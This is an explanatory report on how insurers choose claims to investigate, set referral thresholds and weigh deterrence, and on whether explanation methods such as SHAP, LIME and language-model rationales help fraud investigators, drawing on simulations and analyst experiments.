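*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) examines what happens when an insurer always investigates the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud and then updates its model with the results. The simulated claims had two features, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The probability of fraud was g(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂), where g is the logistic function and the true weights, θ₁ and θ₂, were both 1. The model started with weights of about 2 and 1 and was updated after each of 1,000 investigations.

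The top-score strategy always chose a claim with both features at their maximum. Such a claim is fraudulent with probability g(θ₁ + θ₂), so investigating it gives information only about the sum of the weights. For example, weights of 1 and 1 fit the results as well as 1.5 and 0.5. The estimates were still wrong after 1,000 investigations, and more investigations of the same kind wouldn't have corrected them.

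Suppose the features measured how late the policyholder reported the accident and how new the policy was. The insurer would learn how often late claims on new policies are fraudulent, but not whether lateness or the new policy matters more. It would then give wrong scores to late claims on old policies.

The proposed fix is to choose claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted chance of fraud. Revelas and colleagues give the example of ten car accident claims arriving on a day when the insurer can investigate only one. If the model gave one claim a 50% chance of fraud and the other nine 5% each (invented figures), the insurer would have about a 53% chance of picking the top claim and would otherwise pick one of the other nine. In the simulations, this strategy led to investigations of varied claims and recovered the true weights.

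Revelas and colleagues also compared their strategy with Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploration against immediate reward. Their version sorted claims into 50 groups and learned about each separately. It learned slowly about groups with little fraud because it rarely selected claims from them. That would matter to an insurer, since most claims probably belong in such groups.

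These results come only from simulated data, and the general condition for successful learning is still a conjecture. The condition is roughly that the investigated claims vary enough for the model to separate the effects of different features. The simulation also makes the top-score strategy look worse than it might be in practice, because it assumes an ideal claim is always available. An SIU that investigates hundreds of real claims will see some variety even if it always takes the highest scores.

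Testing the strategies on real claims would require an insurer's data on randomly selected claims that it had investigated. Such data are scarce, and insurers rarely share claims data because they are confidential. Campo and Antonio built their simulator partly for this reason. Researchers can set how common fraud is and how investigations work in the simulator, but they can't tell from it which settings match a real insurer.

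### How many claims to refer

Another hypothetical insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 (2%) are fraudulent. It refers the 1,500 claims with the highest scores, and 450 of them prove fraudulent. Precision is therefore 30% (450 of 1,500) and recall is 22.5% (450 of 2,000). Each investigation costs $800 and each proven fraud saves $6,000, so the insurer spends $1.2 million and saves $2.7 million, a net gain of $1.5 million.

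An investigation breaks even when its expected saving equals its cost. If proving fraud saves $6,000 and an investigation costs $800, then 6,000p = 800, where p is the precision, or the probability that an investigation proves fraud. Break-even precision is therefore 13.3%. If each honest claimant's delay costs $150, whoever bears that cost, the equation becomes 6,000p = 800 + 150(1 − p), and break-even precision rises to 15.4%.

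The insurer now considers referring the next 500 claims in the ranking, where precision would be 12%.

| | First 1,500 | Next 500 | All 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven frauds | 450 | 60 | 510 |
| Precision | 30% | 12% | 25.5% |
| Savings | $2,700,000 | $360,000 | $3,060,000 |
| Cost of investigations | $1,200,000 | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Net gain | $1,500,000 | −$40,000 | $1,460,000 |

The extra referrals lose $40,000, or $106,000 if the insurer counts the cost of delays to the 440 honest claimants among them. Overall precision does not show this loss because, at 25.5%, it is still well above break-even. The insurer should therefore check precision near the cut-off and stop referring claims where it falls below break-even.

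Limited capacity may force the insurer to stop referring claims sooner. If the SIU can handle only 1,000 cases, the insurer should refer the 1,000 most promising claims, and it can use precision among the next 500 to judge whether hiring another investigator is worthwhile. In a quiet month, filling a fixed quota may mean investigating claims that don't justify the cost. With a fixed score threshold, the number of referrals varies, and a storm may produce more than the SIU can handle.

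A threshold based on break-even precision also requires scores that are real probabilities, and they often aren't. Researchers commonly increase the share of fraud in the training data so that a model doesn't ignore it. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues, for instance, raised it from 1.8% to 15% when assessing which features mattered. Without a correction, a model trained on such data could give a claim with a 2% chance of fraud a score of about 16%. The model might still rank claims well, but an insurer using a 13.3% threshold would refer that claim by mistake.

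Random investigations are expensive because they rarely find fraud. Suppose the invented insurer reserved 75 of its 1,500 investigations for claims drawn at random from those it would otherwise leave alone. About 1.6% of those claims are fraudulent, so it would spend $60,000 and expect to find about one fraud. It would need several years of these checks to estimate how much fraud it was missing. The full cost would be higher because 75 claims more likely to be fraudulent would go uninvestigated. Choosing more of the random checks from claims with middle scores would find fraud more often, but would provide less information about claims with the lowest scores.

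### What deterrence adds

The calculation so far treats the amount of fraud as fixed. Economists who study optimal auditing also consider how investigations affect people's decision to commit fraud. In Dionne and colleagues' model, policyholders differ in the moral cost of fraud, meaning how much dishonesty troubles them. A person submits a false claim if it would leave her better off despite that cost and the risk of getting caught. Raising the chance of detection therefore discourages the people with the strongest scruples first.

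The insurer in this model aims to minimise the total cost of investigating claims and paying undetected frauds. Its best policy is to rank combinations of warning signs by how much more common they are among fraudulent claims than among honest ones, and to refer every claim above a threshold. In earlier theory the best policy was to investigate at random, but insurers generally follow fixed rules. Dionne and colleagues reconcile the two by showing that claimants can't fully control which warning signs the insurer will see, so even under a fixed rule they face a chance of investigation.

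Some fraudsters can hide warning signs, and the researchers extended the model to allow for this. A sign remains useful as long as it is still more common among fraudulent claims than honest ones. If 30% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest claims would normally have altered invoices, and half of the fraudsters learned to hide the alterations, the sign would still be three times as common among fraudulent claims. (These figures are invented.)

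Dionne and colleagues applied the model to the large European car insurer, using 13 warning signs. An investigation cost €280, the average claim cost €1,284, and an estimated 8% of claims were fraudulent. Their main calculation left out deterrence, so the threshold was the break-even point, a 21.8% chance of fraud. Under this policy, the insurer would investigate 9.23% of claims, including 67% of fraudulent claims and 4% of honest ones, and 57.8% of investigations would find fraud. The researchers estimated that this would save €21 million on about 500,000 claims, or 41% of the cost of fraud.

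This saving is calculated, not observed. The calculation assumes that investigators always discover the truth, and it depends heavily on the estimate that 8% of claims are fraudulent. At that rate, a combination of warning signs justified an investigation if it was at least about 3.2 times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones. If only 1% of claims were fraudulent, it would have to be about 28 times as common. The Belgian and Norwegian insurers investigated fewer than 1% of claims. They may have missed profitable investigations, had much less fraud, or had higher investigation costs.

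Deterrence lowers the threshold for referral, so it can be right to investigate a claim even when that investigation loses money on its own. The invented insurer would lose $40,000 on its extra 500 referrals. It would recover that if the referrals deterred at least seven false claims of $6,000 each that it would otherwise have paid. If it also counted the delays to honest claimants, the referrals would need to deter 18.

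Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the claims people decided not to submit. Dionne and colleagues could not observe how strongly fraud responds to detection, so they had to assume values. An insurer could justify almost any number of investigations by assuming a strong response. Extra referrals also deter only people who hear about them, from the insurer or from other customers. An insurer therefore has more reason to count deterrence as a benefit if it publicises its investigations and then checks whether suspicious claims become less common, although other causes could produce the same decline.

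If deterrence does work, it creates a commitment problem. Investigations that discourage fraud find less of it, so they begin to look like a waste of money and managers are tempted to cut them. Dionne and colleagues conclude that the SIU should not be a profit centre, because it would then refuse the loss-making investigations that deter fraud. A flat bonus for each proven fraud also causes trouble, because it encourages investigators to concentrate on the easiest cases, so the researchers suggest larger bonuses for types of claim where investigators find fraud less often.

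In this model, the best threshold can also differ between groups of policyholders. The researchers calculated that the insurer should investigate 15.84% of claims from one group whose cars were not insured against damage, and 6.44% from a comparison group. That may reduce the total cost of fraud, but it also means investigating more honest people in the first group.

More recent theory suggests that insurers shouldn't aim to eliminate fraud. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyses a firm that audits everyone at the same rate and finds that deterring all gaming is optimal only as the cost of audits approaches zero. Some people lose little if caught, and deterring them would take too many audits, so remaining fraud is not evidence that the audits have failed.

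Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, consider social services and credit, where an organisation announces an audit policy and applicants respond in whatever way is worst for the organisation. They give efficient methods for computing the best policy, including when the audit budget is limited. Like the invented insurer's break-even point, such a policy depends on accurate estimates, and in insurance those estimates come mostly from claims that somebody already suspected.

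## Producing the reasons for a referral

An investigator who receives a referral needs a reason she can check, such as a note that the claimant's bank account also appears in another claim. She can't tell where to start from a fraud score of 0.30 alone. With rules and simple models, staff can read the reasons directly from how the score was calculated. For a more complicated model, the insurer needs a post-hoc explanation, which separate software computes after the model has produced its score.

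### Rules and models that staff can read

When a red-flag rule prompts a referral, the reason is the rule itself, such as "theft reported 12 days after the policy began". The investigator can't tell from the rule how often such claims turn out to be fraudulent. The insurer could add that from its own records, for example that investigators found fraud in 9 of the last 60 claims the rule flagged.

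A logistic regression is nearly as easy to read. If a new policy has a weight of 0.7, it multiplies the odds of fraud by e^0.7, or about two, whatever else the claim contains. But a new policy and a shared bank account may each be harmless alone and suspicious together, and the model misses this unless someone adds the combination as a separate feature. A decision tree can capture combinations because it sorts claims through a series of yes-or-no questions, which an investigator can follow for any one claim.

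Models this simple may rank claims less well. In a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *Insurance Fraud Detection Using Supervised Machine Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Laine (2026) compared four models on a public dataset of 15,420 motor claims from 1994 to 1996, 6% of them labelled as fraud. XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, performed best.

| Model | Can staff read it directly? | Area under the precision-recall curve |
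|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.15 |
| Decision tree | Yes | 0.20 |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | No | 0.22 |
| XGBoost | No | 0.27 |

Random ranking would give about 0.06, so even the best model was far from reliable. Laine concludes that insurers face a trade-off between performance and readability, but also cites researchers who think readable models can do just as well. Some of them want to abandon post-hoc explanations in high-stakes work because these only approximate what the model does. One old dataset of unclear origin is not enough evidence to settle the dispute.

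Dutch insurers have tended to prefer simple models. An actuary at one insurer told van den Berg and colleagues that a student had once tried neural networks for fraud detection there. The actuary's coworkers liked the insights, but the insurer didn't adopt the method because they couldn't understand why it had selected certain features.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to the inside of a model. The software makes many altered copies of a claim, changing details such as the policy's age or whether the police attended, and runs each copy through the fraud model. It then fits a simple model g to the resulting scores, usually by minimising

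Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here f(z) is the fraud model's score for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's estimate of that score, and π(z) increases as the copy more closely resembles the original claim. The weights in g serve as the reasons for the referral.

In Laine's example, XGBoost scored a fraudulent claim at 78%. LIME listed the policyholder's fault for the accident as the strongest factor. An all-perils policy, an external sales agent, and the lack of a police report or witness also raised the score, while a deductible of only 400 and a Wednesday accident date lowered it.

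These reasons describe how the model behaves around that one claim. An investigator could look for a witness, but she can't act on the day being a Wednesday. The weights also don't show how closely the simple model matches the real one, so the insurer would have to report that too.

### SHAP, with a worked example

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between a claim's score and the average score and divides it among the claim's features. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

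Suppose that a model uses two facts about a claim and gives these scores:

| Information about the claim | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| The policy is new | 0.10 |
| The bank account appears in another claim | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.30 |

How much each fact adds depends on which comes first. If the new policy comes first, it adds 0.08 and the bank account then adds 0.20. If the bank account comes first, it adds 0.04 and the new policy then adds 0.24. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

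New policy: (0.08 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.16

Bank account: (0.20 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.12

Together the contributions make 0.28, which is exactly the rise from 0.02 to 0.30. With n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are available. For a model with 66 features, like the Norwegian one in the previous section, each contribution would involve more than 30 quintillion sets. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample or uses a shortcut such as TreeSHAP, which works for models built from decision trees.

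The contributions explain the score, not whether fraud occurred. The bank account contributes 0.12 even if the other claim on it was an honest one from the claimant's husband. The 0.16 for the new policy doesn't mean a 16% chance of fraud. If the model has learned a false pattern from past investigations, SHAP will reproduce the pattern accurately without showing that it is false.

A chart of contributions can also hide the effect of facts in combination. In the example, the two facts raise the score by 0.08 and 0.04 separately but by 0.28 together, so 0.16 of the rise comes from the combination. SHAP gives half of that to each fact, so the chart shows bars of 0.16 and 0.12. An investigator who sees these bars could easily think that either fact alone would be a serious warning sign. She might also expect the score to drop by 0.16 if the "new" policy turned out to be a renewal, but it would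 drop by about 0.24.

SHAP can explain anomaly scores too. In *Explainable unsupervised anomaly detection for healthcare insurance data* (2025), De Meulemeester, De Smet and colleagues used it at Belgium's largest health insurance fund to show investigators why software had ranked certain care providers as unusual. Working with the fund's experts, they found a previously unknown trend among general practitioners. Here SHAP explains only what is unusual about a provider's billing. The researchers point out that billing data is often not enough to distinguish fraud from mistakes, waste or justified care.

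### Similar past cases and links to other claims

An investigator can also judge a referral by what happened in similar cases. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) tested this idea with data from a major Dutch bank, not an insurer. The software finds past cases with known outcomes that resemble a new alert, then plots them as dots coloured by outcome, with the most similar cases closest together. If most of the nearest dots are false alarms, the new alert looks weaker.

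Deciding which cases count as similar is difficult. Two payments of $9,900 and $10,100 look almost the same, but a model with a cut-off at $10,000 may score them very differently. The researchers therefore also compared cases by their SHAP values, counting two cases as similar if the same features had contributed similar amounts to their scores. This method worked best on three of the four datasets, including the bank's.

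The test used simulated analysts, who gave closer past cases more weight. For example, with a cleared case at distance 1 (weight 1) and a fraud at distance 2 (weight 0.5), the estimated chance of fraud would be 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. On the bank's data, these analysts typically needed about 20 past cases to rank alerts better than the model's own score did. One matching case is therefore weak evidence, although software that shows only the best match might make it look convincing.

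Real analysts may not weigh cases so consistently. An insurer that used the method would also have to separate claims that investigators cleared from claims that nobody investigated, which make up most of its "honest" claims. The researchers suggest showing unverified cases in a different colour.

Links to other claims give the investigator something more concrete to check, and some evidence suggests that such links are informative. De Meulemeester and colleagues cite earlier work on health care providers in which 40% of known fraudulent providers were within two links of another known fraudulent provider.

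In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) tested link features on simulated mobile payments. He added 40 invented fraud rings, each with five accounts and six fraudulent transfers. A model without link features caught 30 of the 39 ring transfers in the test data. A model with them caught all 39 but slightly fewer of the other frauds. Transfers from the same ring could appear in both the training and the test data, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would recognise a new ring.

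Links between claims can be innocent, and a single network score does not show which links produced it. To give the investigator a lead, the software has to show her the path, such as from the referred claim to a garage it shares with a second claim, then to the fraud finding on that second claim.

### Turning a chart into plain lines

Post-hoc explanations usually reach staff as a list or bar chart. In the payment-fraud experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), analysts saw the six features with the largest contributions. Van den Berg and colleagues report that SHAP and LIME charts confuse many people outside data science, because the charts are too detailed for claim handlers and investigators or lack the context they need.

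One Dutch insurer replaced the charts with text. Its claim handlers see a high, medium or low risk rating and three to five plain lines. Data scientists write the translation from the model's output. The lines might direct handlers to an invoice, or to an address known from another claim, and include that claim's number. Handlers might also read that the price is highly unusual for such a claim, or that another policyholder used the same email address in a similar claim.

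For the claim in the Shapley example, with a few details added, the translation could look like this:

| On the chart | On the handler's screen |
|---|---|
| policy_age_days = 12: +0.16 | The policy began 12 days before the accident. Check when the customer bought the car. |
| account_other_claims = 1: +0.12 | The bank account also appears in claim 48213, from another policyholder. Compare the two files. |
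| weekday = Wednesday: −0.001 | (Nothing) |

SHAP can show that a shared bank account raised the score, but another program has to look up which other claim uses the same account. Someone also has to write a sentence for each feature in advance and decide which features are worth showing.

Those choices can mislead. A text that includes only features that raised the score is one-sided, so it should also mention any important feature that lowered the score. It is reasonable to leave out a weekday that had almost no effect and that nobody can investigate. It would be wrong to leave out the driver's age for the same reason if it was the main reason for the referral, because the investigator would then see a list of leads that didn't explain the score.

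The lines also help when the handler contacts the customer. The actuary in the Dutch study pointed out that a handler who doesn't know why she is requesting a document will struggle to answer when the customer asks why.

### Honest and fraudulent claims can get the same reasons

SHAP explains why a claim scored highly, and false referrals score highly too. Drawing on their work for a Dutch health insurer, Zitouni, Postema and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainable AI in fraud detection*, a briefing from the consultancy Milliman, that the reasons for correct and false referrals can therefore look alike. When they do, a list of reasons does little to help an investigator decide which cases to close quickly.

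The motor claims in the Turku thesis show the problem. One fraudulent claim scored high mainly because the policyholder was at fault. In an honest claim that was wrongly flagged, the same factor and an all-perils policy outweighed nearly everything else in the file. Laine found this pair of factors behind many other false alarms.

Zitouni and colleagues propose training a second model only on claims that the first model flagged, relabelled as true or false alarms. The second model predicts which kind a new referral is, and SHAP explains that prediction. Suppose that 80% of an insurer's fraudulent referrals and 80% of its false referrals involve new policies. A new policy may be the first model's top reason for a referral, but it doesn't help distinguish the fraudulent referrals from the false ones. If the police attended 10% of the accidents in the fraudulent referrals and 50% of those in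 the false ones, police attendance would be a reason to suspect a false alarm.

This explanation is closer to what the investigator has to decide. The briefing reports "beneficial insights" but gives no measured results. Training data is likely to be scarce, because an SIU may have only a few hundred past referrals with clear outcomes. The second model also learns from the first model's mistakes on the first model's training data, where mistakes are usually rarer than on new claims. An insurer could avoid this by using mistakes on claims that the first model had not seen.

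If the second model can recognise false alarms, the insurer could use its predictions to improve the ranking and refer fewer honest claims. Explaining the predictions to investigators would still be useful for borderline cases, but an investigator might close a fraudulent claim after reading a persuasive list of reasons to think it honest.

A simpler change would be to compute SHAP values against other referred claims instead of all claims. If nearly every referral involves a new policy, the new policy then contributes almost nothing, and the features that set a particular referral apart rank higher. The values would still explain only the first model's score, so they can't correct its mistakes.

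### Reasons that depend on the method and its settings

Different methods can give different reasons for the same score. *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) describes a case of this at Achmea, a large Dutch insurer. Achmea had trained a model on about 40,000 sick-leave insurance policies, 129 of them labelled as fraud. The model combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each and had an estimated error rate of 27.7%.

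The researchers built two dashboards that used three techniques. The first technique followed a policy through each tree, attributed each change in the predicted fraud rate to the feature that caused the split, and averaged the results over the trees. The second varied one feature at a time and plotted how the score changed. The third extracted short rules that reproduced the model's behaviour for similar policies.

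Each technique picked out a different set of important features, partly because the model relied on combinations of features. Changing one feature alone therefore barely changed the score, and most of the plots from the second technique were almost flat. Collaris and colleagues thought the explanations might be equally valid, but found that they didn't combine into a coherent account. The five fraud experts who tried the dashboards trusted them anyway, and didn't question the explanations even when the researchers provoked them to.

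LIME and SHAP disagreed in the Turku thesis as well. LIME often listed the lack of a witness or police report among the top reasons for suspicion, while SHAP gave both little importance. Only 0.6% of claims had a witness and 2.8% a police report. Adding a witness to a claim would change its score considerably, which is what LIME measures. But SHAP compares a claim with the average, and almost every claim lacks a witness, so the lack of one hardly sets a claim apart. Laine counts this in favour of SHAP. That seems right for an investigator who wants to know why the insurer referred this claim and not another.

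Even within one method, such as LIME, someone has to choose how far the altered copies may stray from the original claim. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) varied that distance on small artificial datasets, fitting 500 simple models at each distance, and the weights changed as the distance grew. The choice of distance can therefore change the reasons, even when the claim, the fraud model and the score stay the same.

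There is no agreed way to choose the best settings. *ExplainExplore* (Collaris and van Wijk, 2020) says this is because judging explanations is subjective, and presents a tool that lets data scientists adjust the settings to fit their preferences and knowledge of the field. This may help them debug a model, but it seems risky for referrals, because an expert could keep adjusting until the explanation matched what she already believed. *RATE-Analytics* (Collaris, Pechenizkiy and van Wijk, 2024), a later summary of their work with Achmea and Rabobank, reports that a small difference in technique can lead to a large difference in interpretation.

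An insurer can at least fix its settings and record them with each referral, so that the same claim always gets the same reasons. The payment-fraud experiment similarly fixed the random seed and used 5,000 altered copies per case. Fixed settings make the reasons repeatable but not necessarily right. A stricter approach would be to compute the reasons under several sensible settings and show only those that appear every time.

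### Correlated factors and false causes

SHAP can split a contribution between related features, so that each ranks lower in the list of reasons. Suppose a garage's address and phone number always match the same past frauds and together add 0.18 to a score. If the model uses them interchangeably, SHAP gives each 0.09. A shared bank account that adds 0.12 then appears to be the strongest reason, although the garage adds more in total.

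Something similar happened in the Turku thesis because the model stored each car manufacturer as a separate yes-or-no feature. No single make was important, but when Laine added up the makes' contributions, manufacturer became the fifth most important feature. Insurers can group related features this way before writing the text for investigators, though someone has to decide which features belong together.

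Correlation also causes problems in the calculation itself. To estimate a score without certain details, SHAP software commonly fills them in from other claims. It may then combine a policy that is 12 days old with a history of five claims under that policy. The model was not trained on any claim like this, so its score may mean little, but the score still affects the contributions.

Investigators may also read the reasons as causes. Collaris and colleagues report that the fraud experts at Achmea did so, although the model had found only correlations. A new policy, for example, may be more common among fraudsters without causing fraud, because some people buy insurance after the damage has happened. Or it may only be more common among the claims that handlers referred in the past. The investigator sees the same reason in both cases. In their summary of the project, Collaris and colleagues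 warn that a model trained on fraud experts' labels can reproduce those experts' biases.

Some reasons reflect how an insurer stores its data. At Achmea, a placeholder such as 9999 could stand in for a missing value, and the model treated it as an actual value. A rule extracted from the model might then link fraud to a sickness lasting less than 50 years. This condition only separates policies with a recorded duration from those without one.

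A feature can affect the score of a single claim in the opposite direction to its overall association with fraud. Drivers aged 20 or younger had a higher fraud rate in the Turku data, but in one fraudulent claim the driver's age of 20 lowered the score considerably because of how the model combined it with other features. An investigator would be wrong to conclude from this explanation that young drivers commit fraud less often.

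### Reasons written by language models

A large language model can read the documents in a claim and write a fluent explanation, which would save data scientists from writing a sentence for every feature. However, SHAP values come from a defined calculation on the fraud model, whereas a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict. The verdict may also be wrong.

Sharma's July 2026 preprint tested this on simulated payments. A fraud model scored the payments, and an investigating agent then examined 60 with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent. The agent was a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with tools for retrieving the payment's details, the score and its five largest SHAP contributions, links to other accounts, and the distance to similar past cases. It had to give a verdict (fraud, not fraud or escalate) and a written rationale.

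The agent was right in 39 cases (65.0%). A rule that called every payment with a score of at least 0.5 fraudulent was right in 43 (71.7%). Their decisions differed on eight payments. In six of these, the agent replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, often with a coherent rationale.

In all eight disagreements, the score pointed to fraud and the agent chose "not fraud" because the payment was closer to past legitimate payments than to past frauds. One was a fraudulent withdrawal of about 411,567 from the simulation, with a score of 0.677. In its rationale, the agent called the score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that nine different senders had paid into the receiving account. It still concluded that the payment was legitimate, because the nearest legitimate example was at a distance of 0.014 and the nearest fraud at 0.072.

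The agent relied on one or two nearest cases of each kind, whereas the simulated analysts at the Dutch bank needed about 20. It also never escalated a case to a person. Sharma tried a rule that would escalate a case whenever the agent contradicted a score of at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule flagged two of the agent's errors and none of its correct decisions, but he devised it after seeing the same 60 cases.

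The difference in accuracy is weak evidence that the agent was worse. If each of the eight disagreements had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and newer models might do better. The finding about the rationales doesn't depend on the size of the gap, because the wrong verdicts came with explanations that a reader could easily have accepted. Sharma suggests using such an agent to gather and organise evidence for a reviewer, a role he did not test with fraud analysts.

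Recent tests on insurance claims have mostly covered tasks other than fraud. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) trained a model on past warranty claims to draft corrective actions, and its drafts closely matched the insurer's usual practice in format and content. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) extracts information from medical records in claims but leaves behaviour that might indicate fraud to future research. It adds that actuaries may need validated methods for explaining a language model's findings to regulators and auditors.

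The most detailed test is *InsClaimBench* (2026), which covers whether a policy pays and how much. Six language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 3,780 motor, property and health claims. GPT-5.6 Sol had also written the claim files, using real claim materials and rules that experts helped to define. The models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases. Four claims experts who reviewed a sample averaged 97%.

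The models also judged, in separate requests, whether each relevant rule applied. Their accuracy on single rules reached 95%, but no model got every rule right in more than 36.9% of claims. With about 23 rules per claim, a model that is right 95% of the time will usually make at least one mistake. Some correct payment decisions therefore came with wrong judgments about individual rules, so a correct decision does not prove that the reasons behind it were sound.

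*InsClaimBench* also changed selected facts in a claim to see whether the models changed the right conclusions. When a changed fact should have reversed a broader judgment, such as what caused the loss, the models failed to reverse it in 29% to 40% of the cases they had originally judged correctly. A similar test for fraud referrals would be to replace a suspicious invoice with a genuine one and check whether the written reasons still mention the suspicious one.

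## Whether showing the reasons helps investigators

Dutch insurers disagree about whether the people who examine a suspicious claim should see why the model flagged it. Van den Berg and colleagues describe one insurer whose claim handlers get a short written explanation with each flagged claim, and another whose investigators start with what an ethicist there called "a clean slate". The second insurer uses scores to decide which files come first, but its investigators don't see an exact score or the factors behind it.

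The study mentions several companies that withhold detailed reasons but quotes only the ethicist on this practice. The two managers who described written explanations both work for the same insurer, so it is unclear how common each practice is in the rest of the industry.

### The case for each side

The main argument for showing reasons is that an investigator can't tell from a score alone where to look. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a "cold start" problem among investigators of security product misuse. With only a risk score, they didn't know whether to begin with the browser, the event or the IP address, so the developers added a separate score for each source of data. A claims investigator similarly has to choose whether to start with the invoice, the photographs, the policy's history or the phone notes.

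The argument for showing reasons is stronger when the evidence lies outside the claim file. Without the reasons, an investigator may never open another policyholder's claim that uses the driver's bank account. Reasons can also expose the model's mistakes. If a claim is flagged because the policy is 12 days old, an investigator who knows the policy is a renewal can discount that reason at once.

The argument for a clean file is that the machine's reasons may narrow the investigation before it starts. The ethicist said that a list of factors might "color their judgement". Suppose the list for a collision claim includes a new policy and a late report. The investigator could spend two weeks on how the driver bought the policy and never notice that the photographs show a different car. If the claim is honest, she may treat an ordinary delay as a sign of guilt because it is on the list. At worst,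 this becomes automation bias, where she follows the machine's advice even though her own evidence contradicts it.

Giving the investigator a file without the model's reasons also makes her verdict a better check on the model. If she checks only the listed reasons, the next model, trained on her verdicts, will learn mostly about the kinds of fraud the current one already flags.

Neither showing nor withholding the reasons removes bias. The ethicist accepted that investigators are already biased because they know a file was referred as possible fraud. The head of anti-fraud at the insurer that shows reasons also worried about tunnel vision, but associated it with investigators who have worked the same way for many years and keep digging for something suspicious. Even without the machine's reasons, an experienced investigator has her own list of warning signs.

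A proper test of the reasons has to compare people's decisions with and without them, because asking staff whether they like the reasons doesn't settle the dispute. The five fraud experts at Achmea called the dashboards highly useful, but they also trusted conflicting explanations. Collaris and colleagues write that the dashboards dramatically sped up the filtering of cases, but they give no timings.

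### Two experiments with the same three analysts

The closest such tests come from two studies of payment fraud, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) and *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022). Both involved the same online retailer and the same three professional analysts. The retailer's model automatically approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones. The analysts mostly review the purchases in between, where the model is least certain.

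Both experiments had three stages. The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, such as the addresses and the card's history. They then saw the model's score as well, and finally the reasons for the score. The reasons came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed six features, with those that raised the score in red and those that lowered it in green.

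In the 2021 experiment, half of the purchases were fraudulent and the analysts could only approve or decline them. They reviewed 200 purchases in each of the first two stages and 300 with each type of explanation.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest purchases declined | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
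| With SHAP reasons | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| With LIME reasons | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter reasons | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

Seeing the score saved analysts about 15 seconds per purchase but lowered their accuracy to barely better than chance. The fall in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which counted as significant only because the study set its threshold at 0.10 instead of the more common 0.05. Adding reasons seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy, but accuracy with reasons did not differ significantly from accuracy with the score alone.

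The analysts also agreed with each other most often when they saw LIME's reasons. On a small set of purchases that all three reviewed, pairs of analysts agreed 85% of the time with LIME's reasons and 63% with the score alone. However, LIME put the same feature in about 90% of its explanations, and seeing the same reason repeatedly may well increase agreement without improving accuracy. The analysts rated LIME lower than the other methods for helping them decide quickly.

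Amarasinghe and colleagues thought the first experiment differed too much from the analysts' real work, so they ran a new one. It used 500 purchases per condition and a fraud rate of 15%, the actual rate among reviewed purchases. Analysts could now escalate a purchase to a senior colleague. The researchers also added two placebo conditions, one showing features picked at random and the other showing irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the IP address.

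| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Mean time | Escalated | Percent Dollar Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 s | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 s | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| With SHAP reasons | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 s | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| With LIME reasons | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 s | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter reasons | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 s | 2.8% | 10.0% |
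| With random reasons | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 s | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant reasons | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 s | 1.6% | 9.7% |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. The times appear to include an added ten minutes for each escalated purchase, to allow for the senior colleague's work. If so, about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer escalations, and the analysts' own time fell only from about 44 seconds to 38.

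Showing reasons did not significantly improve any measure of correct decisions. SHAP and TreeInterpreter reasons made the analysts significantly slower than the score alone, and random reasons did about as well as real ones. But the analysts reported being sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with real reasons, compared with 24% with the score alone.

Participants also rated the information much lower when the reasons were random or irrelevant, so they could tell good reasons from bad ones. This made no difference to how well they decided. An insurer that surveyed its staff after introducing reasons could easily mistake their confidence for better decisions.

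### Measuring mistakes in money

The last column of the table shows the retailer's loss from wrong decisions as a share of the revenue it could have earned by getting every decision right. Accuracy counts every mistake equally. Percent Dollar Regret (PDR) weights each mistake by the value of the purchase and the type of error:

PDR = (0.8 × value of honest purchases declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all honest purchases)

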